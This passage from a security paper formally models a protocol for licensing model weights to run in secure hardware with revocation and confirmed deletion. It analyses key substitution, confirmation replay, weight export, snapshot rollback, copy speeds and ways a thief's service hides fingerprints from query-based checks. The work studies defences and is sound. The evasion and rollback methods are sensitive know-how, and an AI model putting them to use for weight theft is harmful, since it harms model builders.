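Here b is the broker's signing key and a is the signing key in a machine's hardware, which also serves as the machine's name. Each licence gets a new number l. The broker has four rules:

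```
rule Challenge:                    // message 1
  [ Active(l, a), Fr(n) ]
  -->
  [ Active(l, a), Asked(l, a, n), Out(n) ]

rule Release:                      // message 3
  [ Active(l, a), Asked(l, a, n), !ModelKey(k), !BrokerKey(b),
    In(sign(<'ok', 'attest', n, E>, a)) ]
  --[ Released(l, a, n, E) ]->
  [ Active(l, a), Out(seal(<k, sign(<'lease', n>, b)>, E)) ]

rule Revoke:                       // message 4
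  [ Active(l, a), !BrokerKey(b), Fr(r) ]
  --[ Revoked(l, a) ]->
  [ Pending(l, a, r), Out(sign(<'revoke', pk(a), r>, b)) ]

rule Confirm:
  [ Pending(l, a, r), In(sign(<'ok', 'deleted', r>, a)) ]
  --[ Confirmed(l, a) ]->
  [ ]
```

The constant `'ok'` stands for the approved measurement. `Release` mentions the private key a only to specify which machine must have signed the report. A real broker would check the signature with the public key. The runtime also has four rules:

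```
rule Attest:                       // message 2
  [ Idle(a), In(n), Fr(e) ]
  --[ Attested(a, n, pk(e)) ]->
  [ Waiting(a, n, e), Out(sign(<'ok', 'attest', n, pk(e)>, a)) ]

rule Load:
  [ Waiting(a, n, e), !BrokerKey(b), In(enc(W, k)),
    In(seal(<k, sign(<'lease', n>, b)>, pk(e))) ]
  -->
  [ Running(a, e, k, W) ]

rule Use:
  [ Running(a, e, k, W), In(x) ]
  --[ Used(e, x) ]->
  [ Running(a, e, k, W), Out(infer(W, x)) ]

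rule Delete:                       // message 5
  [ Running(a, e, k, W), !BrokerKey(b),
    In(sign(<'revoke', pk(a), r>, b)) ]
  --[ Deleted(a, e) ]->
  [ Idle(a), Out(sign(<'ok', 'deleted', r>, a)) ]
```

`Use` puts the `Running` fact back, so the runtime can answer any number of queries. `Delete` represents erasing k, W and e by not putting `Running` back.

Company A can also load software of its own into the TEE. The hardware will sign reports for that software, but with a different measurement:

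```
rule OtherSoftware:
  [ !Hardware(a), In(<m, data>) ]
  --[ NotEqual(m, 'ok') ]->
  [ Out(sign(<m, data>, a)) ]
```

The broker, the hardware and the approved runtime are honest. The intruder controls everything else on A's premises, including the disks, the network and the machine's operating system. No rule reveals the private keys a, b or e. Whitefield and colleagues made a similar assumption about the keys in cars.

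The rules omit details that a real Tamarin file would need, such as function declarations. The lease has no expiry time because the model has no clock.

### Five properties

In the formulas below, `Event@i` means that the event happens at time i, and `K(m)@i` means that the intruder has m at time i. Each formula must be true in every trace.

| Property | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Key secrecy | The intruder never learns k | Made(W, k)@h ⇒ ¬∃i: K(k)@i |
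| Attested release | The broker releases k only to a key that an approved runtime attested for this nonce | Released(l, a, n, E)@i ⇒ ∃j < i: Attested(a, n, E)@j |
| No late release | The broker never releases k under a licence it has revoked | Revoked(l, a)@i ∧ Released(l, a, n, E)@j ⇒ j < i |
| True confirmation | If the broker accepts a confirmation, the machine deleted its copy after the order | Revoked(l, a)@i ∧ Confirmed(l, a)@j ⇒ ∃e, d: Deleted(a, e)@d ∧ i < d < j |
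| No use after deletion | A runtime answers no queries after deleting its copy | Deleted(a, e)@i ∧ Used(e, x)@j ⇒ j < i |

If the intruder delivers every message, the rules `Setup`, `Machine`, `Grant`, `Challenge`, `Attest`, `Release`, `Load`, `Use`, `Revoke`, `Delete` and `Confirm` can fire in that order. An honest run can therefore finish, so the five properties are not vacuously true.

In Tamarin, an analyst can check this with a lemma marked "exists-trace". The lemma also catches mistakes in the model's restrictions, which are needed to define `NotEqual` and to ensure that `Setup` fires once. Tamarin Prover's *Property Specification* explains that a restriction removes traces from the analysis, so one that is too strong could remove every successful run.

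#### Attested release

`Release` can fire only on a report that contains `'ok'`, `'attest'`, n and E and is signed with the key a. The intruder doesn't have this key, and `OtherSoftware` never signs anything that starts with `'ok'`, so the approved runtime must have signed the report. Of the runtime's two signed messages, only the one from `Attest` contains `'attest'`, so the runtime on machine a must have attested n and E earlier.

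`Release` also consumes the fact `Asked(l, a, n)`, so the broker can release k only once per nonce. Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-TLS*, describe a protocol that attests an ordinary program that calls a TEE. They used Tamarin to prove a similar requirement as a separate lemma, that the verifier never accepts two pieces of evidence for the same nonce.

#### Key secrecy

The key k appears in two places in the messages. It is the encryption key in enc(W, k), and in this model nobody can recover a key from a ciphertext. Message 3 contains k encrypted with E. Attested release implies that the approved runtime created E's private key, and no rule sends that private key anywhere, so the intruder can't decrypt message 3.

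#### No late release

Each licence has one `Active` fact. `Challenge` and `Release` consume it and put it back, while `Revoke` consumes it permanently, so `Release` can't fire for that licence after revocation.

The proof would fail if the broker checked the licence only when it sent the nonce. The intruder could hold back the runtime's report until after the revocation, and the broker would then release k under a revoked licence. A programmer could easily make this mistake, because the two steps may be in different parts of the program.

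Even the correct version allows the intruder to delay message 3. The broker could release k just before revoking the licence, and the runtime could receive it a month later. The property would still hold because the release came before the revocation, but the runtime would start work under a licence that had ended. Only a lease with an expiry time can prevent this.

#### True confirmation

The broker creates r when it sends the order, and `Confirm` accepts only a report that contains r and the approved measurement. By the same argument about signatures, only `Delete` can have produced that report. The runtime can't have used r before the broker created it, so the deletion came after the order and before the confirmation.

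#### No use after deletion

`Use` needs a `Running` fact that contains e, and `Delete` removes that fact. `Load` can't create another, because it would need a `Waiting` fact with the same e. `Attest` creates only one such fact for each e, and `Load` has already consumed it.

The runtime deletes e along with k and W because Company A can keep a copy of message 3 on its disk. If the runtime still had e, it could open that copy and recover k without contacting the broker.

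In the model, the secrets are gone once `Delete` removes the fact that contains them, but real software has to overwrite every part of memory that held them. According to the Agentic AI Foundation article, a change of state in a Python program does not establish that this has happened. Cai and colleagues include an erasure routine in the measured software and prevent the compiler from removing its writes as unnecessary.

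### What happens if the report doesn't cover the key

Suppose the hardware signs only `<'ok', 'attest', n>`, and the runtime sends E beside the signature. The broker still checks the signature, the measurement and the nonce, but the intruder can replace E:

1. The broker sends n to the runtime.
2. The runtime returns E and sign(<'ok', 'attest', n>, a).
3. The intruder replaces E with pk(i), where i is its own private key.
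4. The broker finds nothing wrong and sends k and the lease, encrypted with pk(i).
5. The intruder opens the message and uses k to decrypt W.

The trace contains Released(l, a, n, pk(i)), but the runtime never attested pk(i). Attested release and key secrecy are both false. Company A can carry out this attack on the first day of its licence, because it controls the connection between its own machine and the broker.

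The properties of no late release, true confirmation and no use after deletion all still hold under this attack. The broker can revoke the licence and receive a genuine confirmation even though it lost the weights months earlier. An analyst who checked only the properties about revocation would therefore miss the attack.

The formula for attested release must also include E, because the broken protocol would satisfy a formula that required only that the runtime had attested n. A model that assumes a secure connection from the start can also hide the problem. Sasaki and colleagues make this assumption about the connection between their verifier and the TEE, so their proofs don't show whether the connection ends in the right place. They do examine a related attack, in which a malicious program obtains valid evidence from another machine. To prevent it, two TEEs on the same machine must show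 that they can derive the same secret key.

Removing the nonce from the report but keeping E has a milder effect. The intruder can answer a new challenge with an old report, so attested release fails. The broker then encrypts k with an old public key. The intruder never had the matching private key, so k remains secret, but a runtime that has already deleted its private key can't read the message either.

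### What happens if the confirmation has no nonce

For the second break, suppose messages 4 and 5 no longer contain r. The order is sign(<'revoke', pk(a)>, b), and every confirmation from the machine is the same term, sign(<'ok', 'deleted'>, a). The attack needs two licences for one machine:

1. The broker grants licence l₁, releases k and later sends the order to stop.
2. The runtime deletes its copy and confirms. The intruder keeps a copy of the confirmation.
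3. Company A buys a second licence, l₂, and the runtime loads the weights again.
4. The broker revokes l₂. The intruder blocks the order and sends the old confirmation.
5. The broker accepts it, and the runtime continues to answer queries.

No deletion occurs between the second order and the second confirmation, so the true confirmation property does not hold. This is the replay of "stopped, licence 7" in a more complete setting.

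A weaker formula would not detect it. If the formula required only that the machine had deleted a copy before the confirmation, the deletion under l₁ would satisfy it. The formula in the table therefore requires the deletion to come after the order.

Cai and colleagues do not say whether their protocol's final report includes a nonce. Omitting it may be harmless if each TEE has its own identity and the owner revokes it only once, because an old confirmation would still be true. They also write that a missing marker or an invalid report indicates that the cleanup failed. But if there is a Dolev-Yao intruder, a missing report may only mean that the intruder blocked it.

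Even with the nonce, an intruder can keep the order for l₁ and send it again while l₂ is active. The runtime has no record of which orders are old, so it deletes weights that A has paid to use. None of the five properties rules this out, because they protect the builder rather than the customer.

If one machine could run two approved runtimes at once, one of them could delete its copy and send the confirmation while the other continued to work. The rules exclude this because each machine has only one `Idle` fact. A real broker could solve both this problem and the previous one by including E in the order and the confirmation. True confirmation should then require that the runtime that created E also performed the deletion. This change would make r unnecessary, because every session has a different E.

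### Which tools can express the five properties

AVISPA can express three of the properties directly. Key secrecy is an ordinary secrecy goal. Attested release is an authentication goal. The runtime issues a witness event for n and E, and the broker issues a matching request event when it releases k. True confirmation works the same way, with a witness event for r when the runtime deletes its copy and a request event when the broker accepts the confirmation. The order of events then follows because r is new.

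If the goal is injective agreement, AVISPA would report the replay in the version without r, where all confirmations are identical. But it would also report two honest revocations of the same machine as a violation.

No late release and no use after deletion forbid one event after another, and AVISPA's standard goals have no form for this. The HLPSL language that Chevalier and colleagues presented does include an operator for "sometime in the past". With it, no late release would be

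□(released(L) → ¬◆revoked(L)),

where □ means "always" and ◆ means "at some time in the past". Version 1.1 of AVISPA does not accept temporal formulas as user-defined goals, however. An analyst could record revoked licences in a set and add a special event for any release under a licence in that set, but then part of the property would be inside the protocol description, where it is easier to get wrong.

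In ProVerif, key secrecy is a standard query, while attested release and true confirmation are correspondences. *Automatic Verification of Correspondences* (2008) defines correspondences as properties of the form "if one event happens, certain others must have happened before". Like agreement, they have an injective version. If the messages include r, the true-confirmation query can simply match the value of r in the two events.

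The other two properties are harder for ProVerif because they depend on a fact ceasing to hold, which its clauses only approximate. In *ProVerif*, Blanchet (2022) lists "precise actions" and temporal queries among the tool's extensions. These extensions help, but the analyst still has to encode the changing state carefully.

Tamarin can express all five. No late release, for example, is almost a copy of the formula in the table:

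```
lemma no_late_release:
  "All l a n E #i #j.
     Revoked(l, a) @ i & Released(l, a, n, E) @ j ==> j < i"
```

The proof may still need human help, because Tamarin searches backwards from a possible attack. To find the source of an `Active` fact, it has to consider `Grant`, `Challenge` and `Release`, and two of those rules need an earlier `Active` fact, whose source it must then find too. `Running` causes the same kind of loop, since every query consumes and restores it. Tamarin's manual warns that linear facts used in this way can prevent the search from ending. The usual remedy is to prove a helper lemma by induction, for example that every `Active(l, a)` goes back to a single grant, and to mark it for reuse in later proofs.

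### Queries chosen after revocation

All five properties describe the broker, the runtime or the key, but the builder wants company A to be unable to run the model after its licence ends. Formally, if someone chooses a query x after revocation, company A cannot derive infer(W, x).

The query has to be new because the intruder never forgets anything. If A asked a question during its licence and saved the answer, it still has that answer, and no protocol can take it back. A formula about all queries would therefore be false as soon as the runtime had answered one. A further rule creates a query that nobody could have asked before:

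```
rule NewQuery:
  [ Fr(x) ] --[ Query(x) ]-> [ Out(x) ]
```

For a model with a single licence, the property is then

Made(W, k)@h ∧ Confirmed(l, a)@i ∧ Query(x)@j ∧ i < j ⇒ ¬∃t: K(infer(W, x))@t.

The formula starts from the confirmation rather than the order because, after the order, the intruder can still block message 4, send x to the runtime and receive the answer.

The restriction to one licence is also necessary, because if company B had a licence too, A could send x to B's runtime, which answers anyone in this model. With several licensees, the formula needs an exception for answers from a runtime with a valid licence, and the builder needs another way to stop B from answering A's questions.

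The intruder can obtain infer(W, x) in only two ways, and the protocol blocks both.

First, it could receive the answer from the runtime. By *true confirmation*, the runtime deleted its copy before time i, so by *no use after deletion*, that session produces no more answers. The machine can attest again with a new key, but by *no late release*, the broker won't send k to that key. Earlier releases don't help either, because they happened before the machine created the new key.

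The other way is to compute the answer from W and x. The intruder already has x, so it needs only W. W appears outside the runtime's memory only in enc(W, k) and inside the answers to queries. Key secrecy prevents the intruder from decrypting the file, and the model has no rule for recovering W from an answer, so the intruder never obtains W.

The last step assumes that infer(W, x) gives no information about W or about the answer to any other query. In practice, a customer can train another model on answers it has saved, and that model may answer new queries nearly as well. The symbolic property covers only the exact term infer(W, x), so it doesn't rule out a good imitation. W is also a single indivisible value in the symbolic model, so the intruder has either all of the weights or none.

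AVISPA can express this property as a secrecy goal, although it cannot directly express two of the five properties used to prove it. HLPSL lets the analyst declare a function such as infer, which AVISPA treats as a one-way hash. After accepting the confirmation, the broker's role can create x, send it, and declare infer(W, x) secret. The role fixes the order of events, so the goal needs no temporal formula. ProVerif can use a secrecy query in the same way, but may report a false attack in which the runtime answers x after deletion. Tamarin accepts the formula almost as written, since its properties may contain function symbols that have no equations.

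The proof depends on the list of places where W appears. One more rule is enough to change the result:

```
rule Export:
  [ Running(a, e, k, W) ]
  -->
  [ Running(a, e, k, W), Out(W) ]
```

This rule could represent a backup function, a debugging tool or a memory dump that the approved software allows. Attestation doesn't prevent any of these, because the measurement identifies the software without showing that it is safe. The Agentic AI Foundation article also notes that attesting an application doesn't remove an approved export function.

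If the model includes `Export`, company A can load the weights, export W and keep it. The broker later revokes the licence, and the runtime deletes its copy and sends a genuine confirmation. Someone then chooses a new query x, and A computes infer(W, x) on another machine.

All five properties still hold in this trace. The intruder never learns k, the broker releases it only to an attested key and never after revocation, the confirmation follows a real deletion, and the runtime answers nothing afterwards. A's own computation is not a `Used` event because it does not involve the runtime. Only the separate property about new queries fails.

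## Which assumptions fail when weights can be copied offline?

A plaintext copy is an unencrypted copy of the weights outside any runtime the builder trusts. Such a copy can exist because an export function was faulty, the builder delivered the file unencrypted, or an administrator read it from the memory of an unprotected machine. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) mention two such leaks in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*. Meta released its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but it appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent within days. Mistral, a French developer, blamed the other leak on an overenthusiastic employee of a customer with early access.

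### One more rule

The rule below has the same effect as `Export`, which it replaces, but it also records an event, so that formulas can refer to the moment of copying:

```
rule Copy:
  [ Running(a, e, k, W) ]
  --[ Copied(W) ]->
  [ Running(a, e, k, W), Out(W) ]
```

Suppose company A, which the intruder controls, copies W before a successful revocation, and someone then chooses a new query x. Let Iᵢ be the intruder's knowledge just after the copying and Iⱼ its knowledge once x exists.

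1. `Copy` sends W to the intruder, so W is in Iᵢ.
2. The intruder's knowledge never shrinks, so Iᵢ ⊆ Iⱼ and W is in Iⱼ.
3. The intruder also has x, and anyone with W and x can run the model, so Iⱼ ⊢ infer(W, x).

The argument holds for every later x, whatever the protocol does after step 1. Adding a signature, nonce, lease or confirmation therefore cannot repair the failure, so the builder has to prevent the copying.

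The five properties from the previous section remain provable because none of their proofs relies on W being secret. Even key secrecy still holds, because the intruder cannot work out k from W and enc(W, k).

### How the wording of a goal hides the copy

An analyst could translate "nobody uses the weights after revocation" into the property about new queries from the previous section. For a model with one licence, a more obvious translation is:

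Confirmed(l, a)@i ∧ Used(e, x)@j ⇒ j < i.

This formula is true even with `Copy` in the model, although the property about new queries fails, because the formula restricts only the approved runtime, which was already honest. To cover A's own computation on another server, the goal has to refer to what the intruder can derive and name the right term. Key secrecy refers to the intruder's knowledge, but it names k, which is only a means of getting W.

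A secrecy goal for W would detect the problem earlier, on the day of the copying. But in AVISPA, the analyst would have to exclude A from the group allowed to have W.

A builder can still prove something useful about revocation by writing the exception into the property about new queries:

Made(W, k)@h ∧ Confirmed(l, a)@i ∧ Query(x)@j ∧ i < j ∧ K(infer(W, x))@t ⇒ ∃c < i: Copied(W)@c.

If the intruder gets an answer to a new query after the confirmation, somebody must have copied W before that confirmation. This formula holds in the model with one licence. Its advantage over a proof that leaves out `Copy` is that readers can see the assumption about copying in the theorem.

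### Tags and weights compared

The definitions of ownership for RFID tags rely on facts about tags that do not apply to a file.

| Assumption | Tag or device | Plaintext weights | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is one object | One tag with one memory | Any number of identical files | Secure ownership transfer |
| The object takes part in its own use | The tag has to answer | Any suitable computer can run the file | The ownership test |
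| A secret update disables old knowledge | The tag rejects the old secret | Running W needs no secret | Exclusive ownership |
| A server can refuse service | The server rejects the seller's password | Running W needs no server | Exclusive ownership in systems that rely on a server |
| Others can observe deletion | The buyer can try the old secret on the tag | A hidden copy gives no sign of itself | Agreement about deletion |

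The model of van Deursen and colleagues assumes that the item being transferred, T, is a single object. It lets an analyst restrict a participant to one unfinished run at a time, which suits a small chip, but each copy of a file would have to be a separate participant. If T means one particular file, B can have exclusive ownership of its file while A runs an identical copy, so the property holds but is useless. If T means the weights wherever they are, A can create any number of new owners by sending them the file, without anyone releasing ownership. This violates secure ownership transfer, which requires a separate release for each new owner.

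A weights file takes no part in an ownership test. The natural test is whether a company can compute infer(W, x), and any company that has W passes. Under this test, owning the weights amounts to knowing them, and in this model a company never loses knowledge.

**Secret updates.** With plaintext weights, the old owner has the valuable object itself and needs no secret.

A key broker can refuse to release the key k, just as the server in Pradeep and Singh's paper can reject an old password, but A doesn't need k if it already has the weights W.

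The assumption that deletion can be observed fails when weights can be copied offline. Even a true confirmation of deletion covers only the runtime's own copy. No honest role records what happens to a copy on A's backup disk, and A can send the message "I have erased everything" even if that is false.

Copying makes secure ownership and desynchronisation resistance easier to satisfy. An attacker can make a tag useless to everyone by scrambling its secret, but a customer with a backup of the weights is hard to lock out. The backup also helps a dishonest customer keep using the weights after the builder revokes access.

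### Why a new key does not help

When A's licence passes to B, the builder might choose a new key k′, publish enc(W, k′) and give k′ only to B's runtime. A similar secret update works on a tag because the tag checks the secret, but nothing in W checks a key. An intruder that already has W can therefore keep using it, even though it cannot decrypt the new ciphertext.

Encrypting W under a new key protects it only from someone who has the old key k but never saved the old ciphertext. In the example protocol that ciphertext is public, so anyone with k could have saved a copy and could still use it to recover W.

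The builder can protect a new version of the model, W′, by encrypting it with a new key. A cannot compute infer(W′, x) from W. A's copy of W may lose value as better models appear, but it still runs as well as it did at first.

### What a seller or thief may have

The intruder's deductions depend on what the intruder has, regardless of how it obtained the copy. A former licensee that keeps a plaintext file and a burglar who steals one can both run the model, though how they obtained the file matters in court.

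| What the holder has | Key secrecy | No use after deletion | No answers to new queries after confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext only | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Ciphertext and k | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| A running machine | Holds | Holds | Holds, but see below |
| A snapshot it can restore | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Plaintext | Holds | Holds | Fails |

Attested release, no late release and true confirmation hold in all five cases because they describe what the broker sends and how the runtime responds to an order, and none of these holdings changes either.

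The protocol works best when someone has only the encrypted weights. A former customer may keep the encrypted file on its disks, and a thief may steal those disks, but neither can decrypt it. This holds whether or not the builder knows about the theft.

Someone who holds both the **ciphertext and its key**, k, can decrypt the weights once, and the situation is then the same as the plaintext case. It is slightly worse for the builder, because k also decrypts any other version encrypted with the same key.

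A buyer may take over A's data centre, or a thief may gain control of the machine, while the runtime is still working. If the TEE works, the new holder can query the model but cannot read W. The new holder can also block the order to stop. The broker then never receives a confirmation, so the property about new queries is vacuously true even though the new holder still gets answers. A lease makes the runtime stop even if the order is blocked. With the figures used earlier, it stops at most 25 hours and 5 minutes after the builder revokes the licence. If the new holder cuts the power, the runtime loses the contents of its memory and has to ask the broker for k again.

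If a thief copies the unencrypted weights from A's machine, revoking A's licence stops A from using the model, though A did nothing wrong, and leaves the thief with a working copy. If the builder never learns of the theft, it has no reason to revoke anything.

### Restoring an old state

A snapshot is a saved copy of a machine's state. Administrators use snapshots to recover from crashes, and a dishonest administrator can use one to undo a deletion. Two more rules represent this:

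```
rule Save:
  [ Running(a, e, k, W) ]
  -->
  [ Running(a, e, k, W), !Saved(a, e, k, W) ]

rule Restore:
  [ !Saved(a, e, k, W) ]
  -->
  [ Running(a, e, k, W) ]
```

The intruder cannot read the saved state, which may be encrypted. It only decides when to restore it, and that is enough for an attack:

1. A saves the state while its licence is active.
2. The broker sends the order to stop, and the runtime deletes its copy and confirms.
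3. A restores the saved state.
4. Someone chooses a new query x, and the restored runtime answers it.

The confirmation was true when the broker received it. The proof of no use after deletion assumed that a `Running` fact could not come back once `Delete` had consumed it, and `Restore` makes that assumption false. This is called a rollback attack. The previous owner's use of a shortened voucher for a FIDO device is similar, since it also works because the device cannot tell an old record from the latest one.

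TEEs are generally designed to stop the operator from putting old contents back into protected memory, but files on disk are a more common problem. Suppose the runtime saves an encrypted file containing k and the note "licence active", so that it can restart without contacting the broker. After revocation, A replaces the current file with last month's copy. The old file is genuine, so it passes any check of its encryption or signature.

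The usual remedy is a monotonic counter, a number in hardware that can only go up. The runtime writes the counter's value, say 41, into the file. When it deletes its copy, it raises the counter to 42 and thereafter rejects any file marked 41. The example protocol has a simpler defence, because its runtime saves nothing to disk. After a restart, the runtime has to attest again, and the broker refuses to send k under a revoked licence.

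A lease works only if the runtime has a clock or counter that restoring a snapshot doesn't reset. If A takes a snapshot just after a renewal, and the snapshot includes the runtime's count of elapsed time, each restoration gives A up to another 25 hours of access.

Rollback is sometimes a legitimate feature. Van Deursen and colleagues mention an RFID protocol by Dimitriou in which an owner can return a tag to its original state, so that a shop can recognise and repair a product it sold. The tag's designers have to decide who may do this. For a licensed runtime, the customer must not be able to perform a rollback alone.

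### How long copying takes

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies 10¹² bytes, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second, the copy takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds,

or a little over 13 minutes. At 100 gigabits a second it takes 80 seconds, and at one gigabit a second about two hours and a quarter. Smaller models are faster still. Liu and colleagues note that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b runs on a single 80 GB processor, and 80 GB crosses the 10-gigabit link in 64 seconds.

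Most practical leases last longer than that. In the 25 hours and 5 minutes of the earlier example, A could send out 112 copies of the trillion-parameter model. Shortening the lease to ten minutes would not prevent copying, because A can keep renewing its licence honestly until the copy is complete. A lease limits how long the runtime works and has no effect on a file that A has already copied elsewhere.

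Slowing the link helps more. If the machine could send at most 93 megabits a second, one copy would take a day, which might give somebody time to notice. But a patient insider could spread the copying over the whole licence period. Over a year, an average of 254 kilobits a second is enough, which is less than an ordinary video call uses. The calculation also ignores that someone could carry the file out on a disk.

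### Contract and law

Once a plaintext copy exists, the builder has to find it and persuade or force its holder to stop using it. A licence contract can require A to erase its copies, admit auditors and pay damages. The contract usually binds only A, so to act against a thief the builder needs laws that apply without a contract.

Gomes lists liability under intellectual property law for unauthorised extraction, and liability for platforms that host models without attestation. He says liability gives companies a reason to behave but does little about non-commercial misuse. He also doubts that one country's restrictions can contain files that anyone can copy across borders.

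To enforce a contract, the builder also has to know whose copy leaked. *ZK-Trace* (2026), a paper on tracing leaks among several recipients, distinguishes between showing who owns a model, identifying who received a particular copy, and doing either after someone has modified the weights. Identifying the recipient requires a different mark in each copy.

Without such marks, a method can establish only where a model came from. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly each layer of a model changes the data passing through it. This profile stayed recognisable after fine-tuning (further training), pruning (removing parts of the model), quantisation (storing it at lower precision) and merging with other models. But if A and B received identical files, their profiles are also identical.

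Tang and colleagues also show that a weaker test could easily lead to a false accusation. An older method compares the internal representations of two models. Even after they corrected a statistical bias in it, the method rated one Qwen model as more similar to an unrelated model (0.685) than to its own derivative (0.674).

### A different mark in each copy

Liu and colleagues designed PPMoE to give each licensee a marked copy. It works on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them.

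1. The builder gives each licensee a codeword of 16 symbols, each with four possible values. There are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, such codewords.
2. It trains 64 small adjustments to the weights, one for each value at each position.
3. For each licensee, it adds the 16 adjustments that spell the codeword. This needs no further training.
4. To read a symbol, it sends a secret trigger and observes which expert the router chooses.

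If the builder has the suspect file, it can also subtract the original weights to find which adjustments are present. If it can only query a public service, it can compare the service's answers with those of candidate copies. In tests on five models, PPMoE identified every unmodified copy among up to 10,000 licensees when the researchers had the weights. The marked models kept 96.9% of the original accuracy on average. Some lost more, including one that fell from 67.4% to 62.7% on a school mathematics test.

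Modification damaged some ways of reading the mark much more than others. When the researchers removed the least-used quarter of the experts in the marked layers, reading the mark from the router recovered only 69% to 77% of the symbols, while calculating it from the weights still recovered all of them. After fine-tuning, the router method recovered at least 98%, but the fine-tuning was fairly light, at 300 steps of two examples each, and a thief could train for much longer. PPMoE also assumes that the thief lacks the resources to train an equivalent model on the stolen model's answers, and that the original weights and triggers stay secret.

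Several licensees can also combine their copies, for example by averaging the weights, which blurs the codewords. In a test that used only simple averaging, with 10,000 licensees and the standard codeword, PPMoE reliably identified the participants in groups of up to five. A larger set of adjustments raised this to 20, while a smaller set failed completely. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that attackers can easily combine copies of image models marked by current methods into one that reliably matches none of them. It also considers more complex ways of combining copies.

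### When the thief controls the answers

Many other fingerprints are secret questions with unusual answers that the builder trains the model to memorise. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) inserted 24,576 of them into a model with eight billion parameters without a significant loss of quality. When they inserted 8,192, more than 60% survived ordinary fine-tuning.

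To trace a leak, the builder puts each fingerprint into a random selection of copies, then gives each licensee one point for every fingerprint detected in the leaked model that the licensee's copy should contain. With 2,048 fingerprints and a 24.3% chance of each being in a given copy, the licensee whose copy leaked scores about 498 on average and any other about 121. The method also identified at least one member of three-licensee coalitions almost every time. Larger coalitions are much harder to trace because the number of fingerprints that guarantees detection grows in proportion to 2ᴷKᴷ⁺¹ for K members, a factor of 648 for three members and 500,000 for five.

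Reported fingerprint survival varies with the design. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning completely erased an older fingerprint called Chain&Hash, while its own scheme stayed close to 100% after merging with another model. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its marked models kept their fingerprints after fine-tuning on two datasets.

A thief who runs a stolen model as a public service can evade fingerprint checks without erasing the fingerprints. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten fingerprinting schemes by changing what the service accepts and returns. A model tends to be abnormally confident about a memorised answer, so the service can detect that confidence and choose other words. It can also refuse strange-looking questions. For nine schemes, including the 24,576-fingerprint design, the best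 attacks made 94% to 100% of the checks fail, usually with little loss of quality. For the tenth, which hides a statistical pattern in the answers, the best attack made 65% fail.

These attacks hide the fingerprint from someone who can only query the model, but they leave it in the weights. A builder that can get the weights file, for example through a court order, is therefore in a much stronger position, although the study did not test methods that examine the file.

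If an analyst wrote A's copy as mark(W, A) and gave the intruder no rule for removing the mark, the tool would prove that every leaked copy identifies its source. The published attacks on fingerprints contradict the assumption that the mark can't be removed in many cases, whereas decades of cryptography research support the corresponding assumption for encryption.

Even a perfectly preserved mark identifies only the copy, not the person who leaked it. If a thief took the weights from A's server, the mark identifies A's copy, so the contract has to say how far A is responsible for a theft. The builder also has to find the copy or a service that uses it, and may never get anything to test if the thief runs the model privately.

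## Can a previous licensee prove that its copy is gone?

Watermarks and fingerprints help only after a leaked copy turns up. A previous licensee may want to show in advance that it kept nothing, if only to avoid suspicion when somebody else leaks the model. The runtime's signed confirmation covers a single copy inside a TEE. For ordinary memory, researchers have developed proofs of secure erasure, in which a computer called the verifier fills a device's memory with random data and checks evidence from the device that the data is there. If the data takes up all the space, whatever was there before must be gone. Such a proof can be convincing for one small device in a controlled setting, but it cannot show that a company has no other copy.

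### Filling the memory

The idea dates from 2010, when Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, applied it to cheap sensors that might contain malware. Their simplest protocol has two steps for a device with n bits of writable memory:

1. The verifier sends n random bits, R.
2. The device stores R and, once it has received all of it, sends R back.

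Suppose the device secretly keeps b bits of its old data. It then has only n − b bits in which to store R. That space can be in 2ⁿ⁻ᵇ different states, each of which leads to one reply, while R has 2ⁿ equally likely values. The device therefore returns the right answer with a probability of at most

2ⁿ⁻ᵇ ÷ 2ⁿ = 2⁻ᵇ.

An attempt to hide just 20 bits succeeds about once in a million times. The argument doesn't depend on any cryptographic assumption, but the device must receive everything before it can reply. Otherwise, it could send each bit straight back and store nothing.

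To save time, the device can return a short checksum instead of R. An ordinary hash would be unsafe, because the device could calculate it as the data arrived and throw the data away. Perito and Tsudik use a message authentication code (MAC), a checksum that depends on a key, and make the last bits of R the key. The device can't start calculating until the key arrives, so it must first store the rest of R. On a sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the random data took about 59 seconds, and calculating the fastest MAC took another 28.

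The verifier has to know how much memory the device has, and the proof assumes that nobody has added more. It also assumes that the device gets no outside help during the exchange. Perito and Tsudik suggest jamming the radio so that the device can communicate only with the verifier.

### How a helper defeats every protocol

A Dolev-Yao intruder can give this kind of help. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (Trujillo-Rasua, 2019) gave the first symbolic definition of secure erasure and proved that no protocol satisfies it against an unrestricted intruder.

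When an honest verifier V accepts that device b has erased its memory by storing the message m, it issues a claim event. Slightly simplified, the definition is

Claim(V, b, m)@t ⇒ ∃t′ < t: b received or sent m at time t′.

Under this definition, b sending or receiving m counts as evidence that m was in b's memory. The definition does not account for the size of m, so the analyst must separately assume that m is large enough to fill the memory. The property resembles agreement, except that b may be dishonest. For example, b could be a device infected with malware or a server owned by a company that wants to keep the weights.

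The two-step protocol above fails immediately, because the intruder can intercept the nonce and send it back without b ever receiving it. Secret keys would stop an outsider from doing this, but they don't help if b is dishonest. Trujillo-Rasua's proof turns any successful run, of any protocol, into an attack:

1. Take a trace in which the verifier accepts b's proof. The same trace is possible if b is dishonest, since a dishonest device can also follow the protocol.
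2. Add a second dishonest device, c, in the same place as b. It has taken no part in the trace so far.
3. Before the protocol starts, b sends c the secret keys that it shares with the verifier.
4. In the rest of the trace, replace b with c. Whatever b received, c now receives, and whatever b sent, c now sends.
5. This new trace is possible. Since c has the same keys and receives the same messages, it can derive everything that b could derive at each step. It is also in the same place, so every message arrives on time.
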